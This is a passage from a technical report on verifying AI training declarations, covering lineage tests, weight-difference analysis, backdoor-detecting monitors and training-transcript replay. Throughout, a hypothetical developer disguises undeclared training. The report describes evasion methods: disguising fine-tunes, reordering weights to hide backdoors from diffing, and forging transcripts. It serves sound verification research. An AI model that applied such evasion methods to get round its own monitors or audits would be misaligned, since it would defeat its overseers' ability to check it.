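| Child's update compared with the witness's (λ) | Alignment (ρ) | Overlap from the parent | Overlap from the child | Order |
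| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | Correct |
| One fifth | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Undecided |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | Reversed |
| One tenth | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.10 | Correct |
| One thousandth | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | Reversed |

The last two rows use an alignment of about 0.0006, which Li and colleagues found to be typical of public language models. This value explains why the rule works so well on those models. Li and colleagues collected 176 checkpoints from 16 families, each with one base model and several fine-tunes, and took the true relationships from the models' public descriptions. With a single witness, the rule ordered parent and child correctly in 1,469 of 1,542 cases (95.3%). Averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4%. Two earlier methods, which look at each checkpoint separately, were correct in 76.9% and 74.4% of cases.

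The failures fit the formula. Several involve a version of the small SmolLM2 model whose update was tens of thousands of times smaller than the witness's. Others involve three Qwen2.5 models whose updates were nearly identical, with an alignment of 0.9999 or more.

A light disguising fine-tune is therefore the hard case. The families in this study are mostly fine-tunes with updates of similar size, but C has no reason to publish other fine-tunes of the hidden parent, so the verifier might have to use an early checkpoint from the real run as the witness. That checkpoint is 45 trillion tokens from the parent, while the disguise used only 50 billion, so λ is probably small. The disguise may also move the weights back towards their state at 15 trillion tokens, which would raise ρ. Both effects make the rule more likely to identify the disguised model as the parent, as C would want.

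Shuffled hidden units would also be a problem, because the rule subtracts one checkpoint from another entry by entry. The verifier would first have to put the units back in matching order. Li and colleagues found that the rule holds up well under added noise, moderate pruning and storage at lower precision, but they say they did not validate it against deliberate tampering.

The third possibility is that the two candidates share a hidden ancestor and neither is the parent of the other. In that case, both tend to have high overlaps. Li and colleagues used this pattern to tell parent-child pairs from siblings with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, which is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair. This is well below the accuracy for direction, and the method depends on a threshold learned from other families. Still, a clear sibling pattern between C's declared model and an undeclared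 file would give inspectors a reason to look for a third model.

The researchers also built five chains, each with three successive fine-tunes of one base model. Given the base model, an extension of the method recovered the correct order in all five. A verifier might use it to check whether a developer's checkpoints are in the order claimed, although ordering three honest checkpoints is much easier than ordering a long forged series.

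### Lineage from likelihoods

A verifier without access to the weights can still learn something from the probabilities each model assigns to text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) starts from the fact that fine-tuning a model on some examples raises the probability it assigns to them. Much of that increase remains if the model is later fine-tuned on other data.

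If model m gives arithmetic answers a much higher probability than model f does, and the two are about equal on translation, then m probably descends from f by one round of training on arithmetic. Going from m to f would lower the probability of the arithmetic answers, which fine-tuning on arithmetic wouldn't do. If m gives the answers a higher probability on both tasks, f is more likely to be its grandparent. The method calculates the average change in log-likelihood per token for every task and every ordered pair of models, turns the changes into scores, and finds the family tree with the highest total score.

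On 25 trees built from three base models and seven tasks, this method picked the right parent for 74% of the models when the researchers tested it with the actual training examples. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of these trees. Function-preserving transformations can't affect the result because they leave every output unchanged. This gives the method an advantage over all the tests on weights.

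These assumptions are hard to meet here, though, because the verifier needs to know every fine-tuning task, have examples of each, and have every model in the tree. C would withhold both the parent model and the data used for the disguising fine-tune. The method is better suited to checking a family of models whose developers have disclosed the training data but not which model was trained from which.

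### What a relationship proves

The meaning of a test result depends on which checkpoint the verifier compares with the declared model.

| Compared with the declared model | If the test finds a relationship | If it finds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public model that the declaration omits | The declaration is false about where training began | Little, unless the test can withstand rearranged weights |
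| A committed checkpoint from the declared run | The result fits the declaration, but any amount of training may lie between them | The submitted model came from another run, or someone rearranged it |
| An undeclared file from the developer's servers | The two share an origin, and the verifier must work out the order | No link between the file and the declared model |

These tests are strongest in the first row. In the earlier example of a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B declared as a new model, an exact test against the public file would show that the model came from Qwen3 8B. If the developer had shuffled the weights, gate and up matching would probably still show this.

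C's case usually falls in the second row. If C committed to checkpoints from a separate, honest run of 15 trillion tokens and then submitted the disguised model, the test would find no relationship and expose the switch. C could avoid this by committing to checkpoints from the first 15 trillion tokens of the real run. The disguised model descends from those checkpoints, so every lineage test would confirm the relationship. C could also start both runs from the same random weights. The exact tests' null hypothesis assumes separate initializations, so these tests could report a relationship between two separate runs. Zhu and colleagues don't test this case.

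A graded score might help detect the extra 45 trillion tokens. The p-values for related models are all too small to tell apart, but the score in *Training Leaves Traces* falls as training continues, from 0.996 for a light fine-tune of Llama 2 to 0.336 for CodeLlama. An unexpectedly low score between the last committed checkpoint and the declared model could be a sign of heavy undeclared training in between. Nobody has worked out how the score relates to the number of tokens, and it presumably also depends on the learning rate and the kind of data, so for now a low score could justify further questions but couldn't be used to estimate how much undeclared training took place.

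Proving that two checkpoints are related does not show why a developer changed the weights. The tests would give the same result for Developer A's instruction tuning and Developer C's disguise, since each declared model descends from the checkpoint where its fine-tune began. Distinguishing the two requires examining what each fine-tune changed in the weights.

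## Reading the difference between the declared weights and the reference

Once a lineage test has linked the declared model to a reference checkpoint, the verifier can subtract the reference weights from the declared weights. The difference can show how large the change was, which parts of the model it affected, what kind of training probably caused it and sometimes what the training data was about. These conclusions all assume that the reference is genuine.

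### From two files to a set of measurements

The procedure has six steps:

1. Put the hidden units of both models in the same order by gate and up matching, in case C shuffled them, and undo any rescaling or rotation.
2. Subtract each reference matrix from its declared counterpart: ΔW = W_declared − W_reference.
3. Measure the relative size of the change. This is the Frobenius norm of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the Frobenius norm of the reference matrix. A value of 0.02 means that the change is 2% as large as the matrix.
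4. Compare that ratio across layers, and across the different matrices within each layer.
5. Count the entries that did not change at all. A difference with many such entries is sparse.
6. Compute the singular values and singular vectors of ΔW.

The count in step 5 depends partly on the file format. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a two-byte format so coarse that an entry must change by roughly 0.2 to 0.4% before its stored value changes. A fine-tune that changes every entry slightly can therefore leave most of the stored values identical.

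Step 6 splits the difference into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input pattern v and adds one direction u to the output, and the singular value σ sets its strength. The pieces come in order of strength. The stable rank measures how many of them matter:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.03. For four singular values of 5, it is (25 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 25 = 4. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because it only counts the values above zero. The stable rank of 1.03 reflects that the first change consists almost entirely of one piece. The limit of 16 for a merged rank-16 adapter also applies to the stable rank, while full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns could produce a change with a stable rank of up to 4,096.

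### What ordinary post-training changes

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, took these measurements on 12 series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each series starts from a pretrained base and goes through one or more rounds of post-training. For every matrix, they rewrote the difference in terms of the base matrix's own singular vectors, U and V:

P = UᵀΔWV.

The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing connections between input patterns and output directions. The off-diagonal entries connect existing input patterns to different output directions. Suppose a small base matrix has singular values of 3 and 1. Diagonal entries of 0.3 and 0.1 in P would strengthen both connections by 10%, while an off-diagonal entry of 0.2 would send some of one input pattern to the other's output direction. If the matrix isn't square, part of the change can also lie outside the span of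 the base matrix's singular vectors.

Post-training left the singular values almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues compared each matrix's list of singular values before and after by cosine similarity, which exceeded 0.9999 in every round. A similarity that high can still hide a noticeable change in a small singular value. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, although the smaller value has grown by 10%. Cosine similarity also stays the same when a whole list is multiplied by a constant. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training multiplied the main singular values of all layers by nearly the same factor, in both instruction-tuned and reasoning models. A verifier should therefore record that factor and compare the singular values one by one.

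Qi and colleagues also tested whether the diagonal part of the change mattered by removing it from the finished models and running five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 rounds that had improved a model, the average score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a 671-billion-parameter model. Its average score fell by 20.3 points, and it often kept rechecking its reasoning without giving a final answer. This distilled model also had one of the largest changes in singular values, so a model from an honest developer who relied heavily on distillation could look unusual on this measure.

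Where reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning step was only 0.4 to 17% as large as the two steps combined. Reinforcement learning may also change fewer weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that seven reinforcement learning algorithms changed only 5 to 30% of the parameters in ten models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed 5 to 30% of weights and supervised fine-tuning changed about 85 to 95%.

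A sparse change can still have a high rank. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix that is nonzero only on its diagonal has rank 4,096, though only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero. In real models, Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse changes that were spread over nearly all matrices and had almost full rank. A verifier could therefore distinguish sparse reinforcement learning from a low-rank adapter, but distinguishing it from supervised fine-tuning is less certain. Qi and colleagues found no clear geometric distinction between the two, and in one controlled comparison from the same 14-billion-parameter base, both methods produced changes of nearly the same size and direction.

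Low-rank adapters can also leave an intruder dimension, a leading singular vector of the tuned matrix that is nearly perpendicular to every singular vector of the original. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found intruder dimensions in models tuned with adapters and none in fully fine-tuned ones. However, a very large adapter, of rank 2,048, produced none in Llama 2 7B.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an adapter must be before an intruder appears:

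s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)).

Here σ₁(BA) is the adapter's largest singular value, γ is the scale at which the developer adds the adapter to the model, and θ̄ is a threshold calculated from the original matrix's singular values. The result, s*, is the factor by which someone would have to multiply the adapter to produce an intruder. If s* is below 1, the released model should already have one.

On 18 adapters, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. This is limited evidence for the formula, because assigning every layer its adapter's median threshold scores 83%. The formula's score of 0.89 at separating layers with intruders from layers without them is better evidence, since guessing would score 0.5.

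The share of layers with intruders also varied widely between models. With rank-256 adapters trained on mathematics, it was 91% in Mistral 7B and zero in OLMo-2 7B. Finding intruders therefore suggests that an adapter was used, but finding none doesn't rule one out. Neither result shows the purpose of the fine-tune, and C could avoid leaving intruders by fine-tuning all the weights.

### Reading new behaviours from the largest changes

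The size and rank of the difference don't show what a fine-tune taught the model. *Watch the Weights* looks for this in the directions u with the largest singular values. In every layer it takes the output matrix of the attention step and the output matrix of the hidden units, the two that write results back into the vector passed between blocks. The top 20 directions from each give 40 per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

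The method then monitors the model in use by measuring, for each token, the cosine similarity between the model's internal activations and each direction. It keeps a running record of the highest and lowest values during ordinary conversations, and flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

False alarms become rarer as the record grows. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along a given direction. With 1,280 directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2 × 1,280 / n, which is 2% after 128,000 conversations.

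The researchers tested the monitor on three models whose developers had trained them to lose specific knowledge or behaviour:

- 95.42% of the responses on the removed topic set off the monitor in a model trained to produce nonsense in place of harmful content.
- 91% did so in a model trained to forget Harry Potter.
- Only 36.21% did so in a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

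At most 1.79% of ordinary conversations set off the monitor. On nine types of backdoored model, where a secret trigger in the prompt switches off refusals, it caught at least 93% of triggered responses in eight types and 67% in the ninth. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations.

These percentages are for inputs to a model already known to be altered, so they don't mean that the method would recognise 95% of altered models. A verifier would also have to know which topic to ask about, and a fine-tune meant to disguise the amount of training may have no such topic.

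The same directions can also be used for an open-ended audit. The researchers ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two each. Given prompts where emoji would fit, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

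OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could also check what the audit had missed. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the samples they examined, yet no direction matched it. Mathematics made up 4.8 to 7.7% but accounted for only 1.5% of the directions. They suggest that some data doesn't change behaviour much, which fits OLMo's poor performance at mathematics. An audit like this could likewise miss a disguise that changes the weights but barely changes what the model does.

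### When the developer hides the change

Model diffing means comparing two models to find out what changed between them. A verifier can compare the models' weights, or compare their internal activations or output probabilities on the same text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B. In one version, a trigger string made the model mention whales in its answers.

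Their weight method takes the top four directions from the same two matrices in each layer that *Watch the Weights* uses. It translates each direction into a ranked list of words by estimating how a push along that direction, in the middle of the network, would change the final output. For a backdoor about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top of the list. They built five backdoors, trained one of them in two ways, and gave each a second version trained to keep the behaviour's words out of its answers to ordinary prompts. In 11 of these 12 settings, the best weight method placed a word describing the hidden behaviour among the first ten of 72,558 words.

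They then tried to defeat each method. The table gives the position of the best-ranked whale word, where 1 is a perfect result.

| Method | Plain backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Hidden units reordered and rescaled | Only input-reading matrices trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight difference, simple translation | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, improved translation | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
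| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Reordering and rescaling the hidden units hides the backdoor from the weight methods without changing the model's outputs. This test subtracted the matrices as stored, so aligning the units first should restore most of the signal. Training only the matrices that read from the vector between blocks also hides the backdoor, because the method examines only the matrices that write to that vector, and those didn't change. A verifier who measures the size of the change in every matrix would still notice which ones were trained, but an honest developer may also attach adapters to only some matrices.

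Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. When they used an adapter to train a model to comply with harmful requests, the weight method ranked refusal words highly, which looked like a detection. But it ranked them just as highly in the control, so the ranking showed that the fine-tune dealt with refusals, not that it contained a backdoor. A verifier who compares C only with its base model could mistake a similar result for evidence of a backdoor.

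The test conditions were also favourable. Rows with the backdoor made up 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data, all results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the scoring needs a list of target words. If C mixed a small amount of disguising data into a large, genuine instruction set, the largest directions would probably reflect the instruction data.

### Recovering the fine-tuning data

Each training step changes a weight matrix by a sum of products between its inputs and the gradients at its outputs, so the difference carries some information about the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* uses this information to find substitutes for an unknown fine-tuning set. For each document in a large collection of public text, the method calculates how training on it would change the base model's weights. It then selects documents one at a time so that their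 combined change points from the base weights towards the fine-tuned weights.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four topics. They used the method to pick 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on those. The copy reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% when trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% when trained on the real data. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the selected text lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

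However, text can have the same effect as the real data without resembling it. In the Llama experiment, the selected documents shared about 85% of their vocabulary with the real data, but so did randomly chosen documents. A verifier who recovered a plausible instruction set this way would have shown that such data could explain part of the change, but not that C used it.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to recover only the proportion of each category of text in the fine-tuning data. They create artificial checkpoints by blending the base and fine-tuned weights, for example 90% of one and 10% of the other. At each blend, they measure how strongly sample texts from each category would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights. A small network trained on fine-tunes with known proportions then estimates the proportions from these measurements.

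The average error was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, both small, older language models. Assuming equal proportions gives an error of 0.154. An error of 0.046 means, for instance, estimating a category that makes up 30% of the data at about 25% or 35%. The artificial checkpoints worked better than the real ones from training, which would help a verifier who has only the two endpoints.

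C's case is much harder. The news and Llama experiments used 10,000 examples of up to 64 tokens each, or at most 640,000 tokens. C's disguising fine-tune is about 78,000 times as long. Huang and colleagues used sets of 5,000 examples and also needed labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. C could withhold these samples or supply ones that fit a false account.

The training software could also include a penalty that pushes the singular values directly towards those of a 15-trillion-token run. No collection of documents would fully explain the resulting change, and the unexplained part might reveal C's disguise. But ordinary training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights regardless of the data, so honestly declared models would have an unexplained part too.

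### Which measures might reveal a disguise

The middle column of the table summarises measurements on ordinary models, and the last column is inference about C.

| Measure | Ordinary post-training | What C's disguise might look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative size | Reinforcement learning adds far less than supervised fine-tuning | Similar to instruction tuning of the same length |
| Unchanged entries | About 5–15% after supervised fine-tuning, 70–95% after reinforcement learning | Few, as in supervised fine-tuning |
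| Rank and intruder dimensions | Depend on the training method and the base model | Depend on the method C chooses |
| Relative strengths of the singular values | Almost unchanged | Changed, if they differ between short and long pretraining |
| Content of the largest directions | Refusals, mathematics, translation, emoji | Mostly the genuine instruction data that C mixed in |
| Direction compared with pretraining | Not measured in these studies | Partly backwards |

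The first three measures would probably not separate Developer C from Developer A, who tuned on the same number of tokens for an honest purpose. The singular values look more promising. If a 15-trillion-token run and a 60-trillion-token run leave different patterns of singular values, C has to alter a pattern that ordinary post-training barely changes. In 10 of the 12 series that Qi and colleagues studied, the diagonal part made up at most 1.1% of the squared size of the difference, so a much larger share in C's model would be unusual. The two exceptions were honest models, though, so a strict limit could easily produce false alarms.

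C may not need to change the pattern. If the signature is the overall size of the weights, as in *Diffract*, C could shrink every matrix by about the same factor. Ordinary post-training also rescales the singular values almost uniformly, so the verifier could judge only whether C's rescaling was unusually large or in an unusual direction.

The direction of the change would be the most direct evidence of purpose. Suppose inspectors find the hidden 60-trillion-token checkpoint, W₆₀, and already hold a genuine one from the 15-trillion-token point, W₁₅. They can compute the cosine similarity between C's fine-tune and W₁₅ − W₆₀, the path back to the earlier state. If the part of the fine-tune that retraces this path has length 1 and an unrelated part has length 3, the similarity is

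1 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.32.

Two random changes to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would typically have a similarity of about 0.0002, so the signal could still be detectable even if most of the fine-tune were genuine instruction tuning.

The verifier couldn't use 0.0002 as the threshold, because real training isn't random. Qi and colleagues found that in six of 12 cases, a later round of post-training reversed part of the previous one, by more than chance would explain. Honest instruction tuning might likewise reverse a little of pretraining. C could also imitate the signatures of a shorter run without retracing its path, since many different sets of weights can share the same singular values.

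Researchers could test much of this without C's cooperation. They would need an open model with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. One group would fine-tune a late checkpoint to match the signatures of an early one, and another would give the same late checkpoint ordinary instruction tuning of the same length. Comparing the two sets of weight differences would show whether any of these measures can distinguish a disguise from ordinary tuning.

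## Checking the declared weights against the training record

The difference between two checkpoints' weights doesn't show how the developer got from one to the other. An agreement can require the developer to document this in a training transcript that starts from random weights and ends with the declared ones. C actually trained its model on 60 trillion tokens and then applied the disguising fine-tune. If C reports all of this, the transcript records the violation. If C reports only 15 trillion tokens, some step in the transcript is false, and a verifier who reruns that step should get different weights from the ones C reported.

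*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops ways to test such a transcript and lists under-reported training as one use. Shavit's chip snapshots depend on such a test, which his proposal didn't supply. The new method builds on proof of learning, in which a developer uses a transcript to prove ownership of a model. Proof of learning only has to stop cheats who want to use less computation than honest training needs. C has already used four times the declared amount and could use more on a forgery. Choi and colleagues therefore aim for a stricter standard, proof of training data, which should withstand any computationally feasible forgery. They describe their own tests as heuristics that fall short of a proof.

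### Retraining a segment

A segment is the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints. To test segment i, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the recorded checkpoint Wᵢ. The two rarely match exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the mismatch by the average distance that the two versions of the segment moved the weights:

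error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)].

The error is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed 2. If an honestly reported segment moves the weights by a distance of 10 and the rerun ends 0.1 away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 0.01. The verifier can set the tolerance by retraining the same segment several times and measuring how much the results differ.

Suppose C supplies a genuine checkpoint from the 15-trillion-token point and claims to have produced the declared weights from it with 50 billion tokens of instruction tuning, when in fact another 45 trillion tokens of training lie in between. If the recorded distance is 10 and the rerun moves the weights by only 1, in an unrelated direction, the two end points are about 10.05 apart. The error is then 10.05 / 5.5 = 1.83, far above any reasonable tolerance. The rerun takes about two days on 16 H100s.

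Rerunning pretraining takes more compute. With one checkpoint per trillion tokens, rerunning a single segment of the declared run takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 44 days on the same chips. A checkpoint every 10 billion tokens would cut this to under half a day, but the developer would have to store 30 terabytes of weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer instead rerun the chosen segment on its own cluster and save more closely spaced checkpoints, which the verifier tests in turn.

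### Cheaper tests for every segment

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier uses tests that need less to decide which segments to retrain. The verifier compares the distance between successive checkpoints with the distances between neighboring pairs, since an unusually large jump suggests that the record leaves out some training. It also looks for sudden changes in the validation loss, the model's average error on text held out of training.

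The main cheap test relies on memorization. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For a text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

If the average loss on unseen text is 3.00 and the loss on d is 2.95, M is 0.05. If M was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, it has jumped by 0.04. The average jump should be largest at the segment where the transcript places the text. A developer who invents a checkpoint without training on the claimed data would usually fail this test.

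The same jumps limit how much of the claimed data the developer could have skipped:

1. Calculate the jump for a sample of unseen texts and find the cut-off below which the lowest 10% fall.
2. Calculate the jump for a sample of the segment's claimed texts and count the share that falls below the same cut-off.
3. Divide the second share by the first.

Skipped texts behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the cut-off. If the developer skipped a share κ of the claimed texts, the skipped texts put about κ × 10% of the sample below the cut-off, and the texts it did use can only add to that. If 4% of the claimed texts fall below the cut-off, κ can be at most about 4% / 10% = 40%. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything.

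This could catch C in another version of the lie. Suppose C labels the declared weights as the end of the last pretraining segment, which covers one trillion tokens. The real run used that text 45 trillion tokens earlier, so the model has presumably lost most of its memorization of it. C could train on the text again during the disguising fine-tune, but its 50 billion tokens would cover only 5% of the segment. The other 95% would look almost unseen, and the limit on skipped data would rise to around 95%.

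### Attacks caught and missed

Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments of 1,000 steps each. They also used Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers have published checkpoints and the exact data order. In the table, "should" marks an expectation rather than an experimental result.

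| False transcript | Distance between checkpoints | Memorization | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two runs joined into one | Jump at the join | Memory of earlier data stops at the join | Should expose it |
| Blended checkpoints that hide a gap | Smaller steps | Expected pattern missing | Should expose it |
| Extra data in one segment | Spike | Nothing unusual | Exposes it |
| Extra data in every segment | Should show no outlier | Should show nothing unusual | Should expose it in any segment |
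| Part of a segment's data skipped | May show nothing unusual if other data replaces it | Flags it, even at 5% | Should confirm it |

In the experiments on extra data, the researchers added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code to one segment. Memorization tests can't detect such additions because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared text to test.

Adding data to every segment is C's best option among these. C could mix each declared trillion tokens with three trillion undeclared ones, save a checkpoint after every four trillion, and label the checkpoints as one trillion apart. All the checkpoints would come from real training, the model would show the expected memorization of the declared data, and no segment would stand out. But the verifier could find the mismatch by retraining any one segment, because the declared data would be only a quarter of what C used. The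 protocol therefore always retrains some randomly chosen segments, even if none looks suspicious.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss modest additions to a few segments and small direct changes to the weights. They also warn that a developer could hide a large change by using a lower learning rate than reported. A 50-billion-token disguise might be small enough to escape the tests that need little compute if C were hiding nothing else, but C also has to explain the effect of 45 trillion undeclared tokens.

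The loss-based tests take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original run. For each segment, the verifier calculates losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment's data. Calculating losses takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. For C's declared run, this is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about nine days on 16 H100s. Any retraining adds to this total.

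Memorization grew clearer as the models got larger, which is encouraging for a 10-billion-parameter model. But it grew weaker as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, which is where a verifier would look for C's disguise. By the last checkpoints, it had largely faded in the 70-million-parameter model but was still clear in the 1-billion-parameter model.

### When two transcripts lead to the same weights

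Even a perfect rerun doesn't prove that the developer used the recorded data. The developer might find a second, shorter training run that also ends in the declared weights. It could try to do this by choosing starting weights close to the declared ones, or by designing or reordering the data so that each update moves the weights towards them. Choi and colleagues use the term "uniqueness" for the property that rules this out.

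They try to secure it by taking away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and then hashes the results together:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r).

Here H is the hash function, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer can change to run several experiments. A public random number generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. To steer the weights with designed data, C would need to know what the weights will be when the model reaches that data. But changing a single character of the data changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order.

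The rule also prevents C from cutting the record short after the run. The order of the real run comes from the hash of all 60 trillion tokens. If C declares only the first 15 trillion, the verifier will calculate a different seed, which won't match the recorded starting weights or order. C would have to plan the lie before the real run begins, for example by mixing undeclared data into every segment. But Choi and colleagues allow a new seed for each batch of data if a developer receives its data in stages, and C could then end the declared record at the boundary between two batches.

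To check the order, the verifier takes texts that the seed assigns to a segment and counts how many have a larger memorization jump than the median training text. If the order is wrong, about half should exceed the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of a count at least that high by chance is about 0.002.

The defence against chosen starting weights rests on an informal argument. Hidden units can appear in any order, so training has vast numbers of equivalent end points, and random starting weights are very unlikely to lead to one in particular. The argument assumes that these end points lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues do not prove. Baker and colleagues add that compute accounting, which is separate from the transcript, would limit how much computation a developer has for making forgeries. Scher and Thiergart list partial reruns among the ways to confirm what declared chips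 were doing, so reruns would also help the accounting.

### Replay in more recent systems

The choice of tolerance was a weak point of proof of learning. Fang, Jia and colleagues concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody could build a provably robust check without better understanding how noise affects training.

Exact replay would remove the problem, because every honest rerun would match to the last bit. *OVIG* describes this as difficult to deploy in optimized training, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it slows training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by only 1.6 to 8.2%. The slowdown could be much larger when developers split individual matrices across chips, because the deterministic settings available for that reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%. Exact replay may therefore be practical for a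 model of C's size, depending on how the developer distributes the work.

Liu and Sharma's system replays a random 1% of updates. It reliably detected added, removed and substituted training text, and their comparison confirmed that Choi and colleagues' memorization approach can't reliably detect additions. If each update has a 1% chance of replay, the probability that none of k false updates is replayed is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 updates and below 1% for 500. C's disguise alone takes about 17,000 updates at three million tokens each, so C could hardly falsify them all in the record without getting caught.

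Random checks are weaker when the false part of the record is concentrated in one place. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a share s of segments is fabricated, checking k random ones, chosen after the developer has committed to the checkpoints, catches at least one with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If only one of C's 15 segments is false, five random checks have a probability of 1 − (14/15)⁵, or about 29%, of finding it. A verifier should therefore always retrain the last segment and all declared post-training, and check the other segments at random.

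Nguyen and colleagues also tried to avoid replay by comparing statistics from each training step with those of an honest reference run. Fabricated records that copied genuine statistics looked no more unusual than honest ones, and could be detected only by retraining. The full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trains its own reference model, and this would be a heavy burden for runs near the treaty's cap.

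*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies replay to fine-tuning that a customer pays a provider to do. The provider records the hash of the complete starting checkpoint, saves the full training state at regular intervals, and seals the record before the auditor selects steps at random. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it and reruns training from there. If the provider saves the state every 100 steps, each check requires at most 100 steps of retraining.

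An audit like this could confirm C's declared instruction tuning with little compute, but every replayed step would also match if C had supplied already disguised weights as the starting checkpoint. The transcript therefore has to cover all training from the random initial weights, even if the verifier mainly suspects the fine-tune.

### Traces of the data order in finished weights

A verifier can also test part of the record without intermediate checkpoints. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that finished models assign slightly higher probabilities to text they saw later in training. Their test measures the Spearman correlation between each text's position in the training order and the probability the model assigns to it. If a developer shuffled its data at random, a model unrelated to that run should show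 no correlation beyond chance, so the test gives an exact p-value.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it can be statistically significant if enough texts are tested. With a correlation of 0.01, testing 10,000 texts gives a p-value of about 0.16, while a million texts give one below 10⁻²³. Some texts are easier for any model to predict. Subtracting the probabilities assigned by an independent reference model corrects for this and reduces the number of texts needed about tenfold.

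Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three cases with the highest p-values, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also revealed what looks like a mistake in a published training record. The documentation for a widely used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model says its developers trained it on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the test linked the model to the data order of the original version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This is evidence from finished weights that a declaration about training was wrong, although the error was presumably innocent.

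The *Pythia* paper itself had reported that training order has little effect on memorization (*Pythia*, 2023).

 That earlier experiment measured whether models could reproduce text word for word, which is a much coarser measure than a small change in probability.

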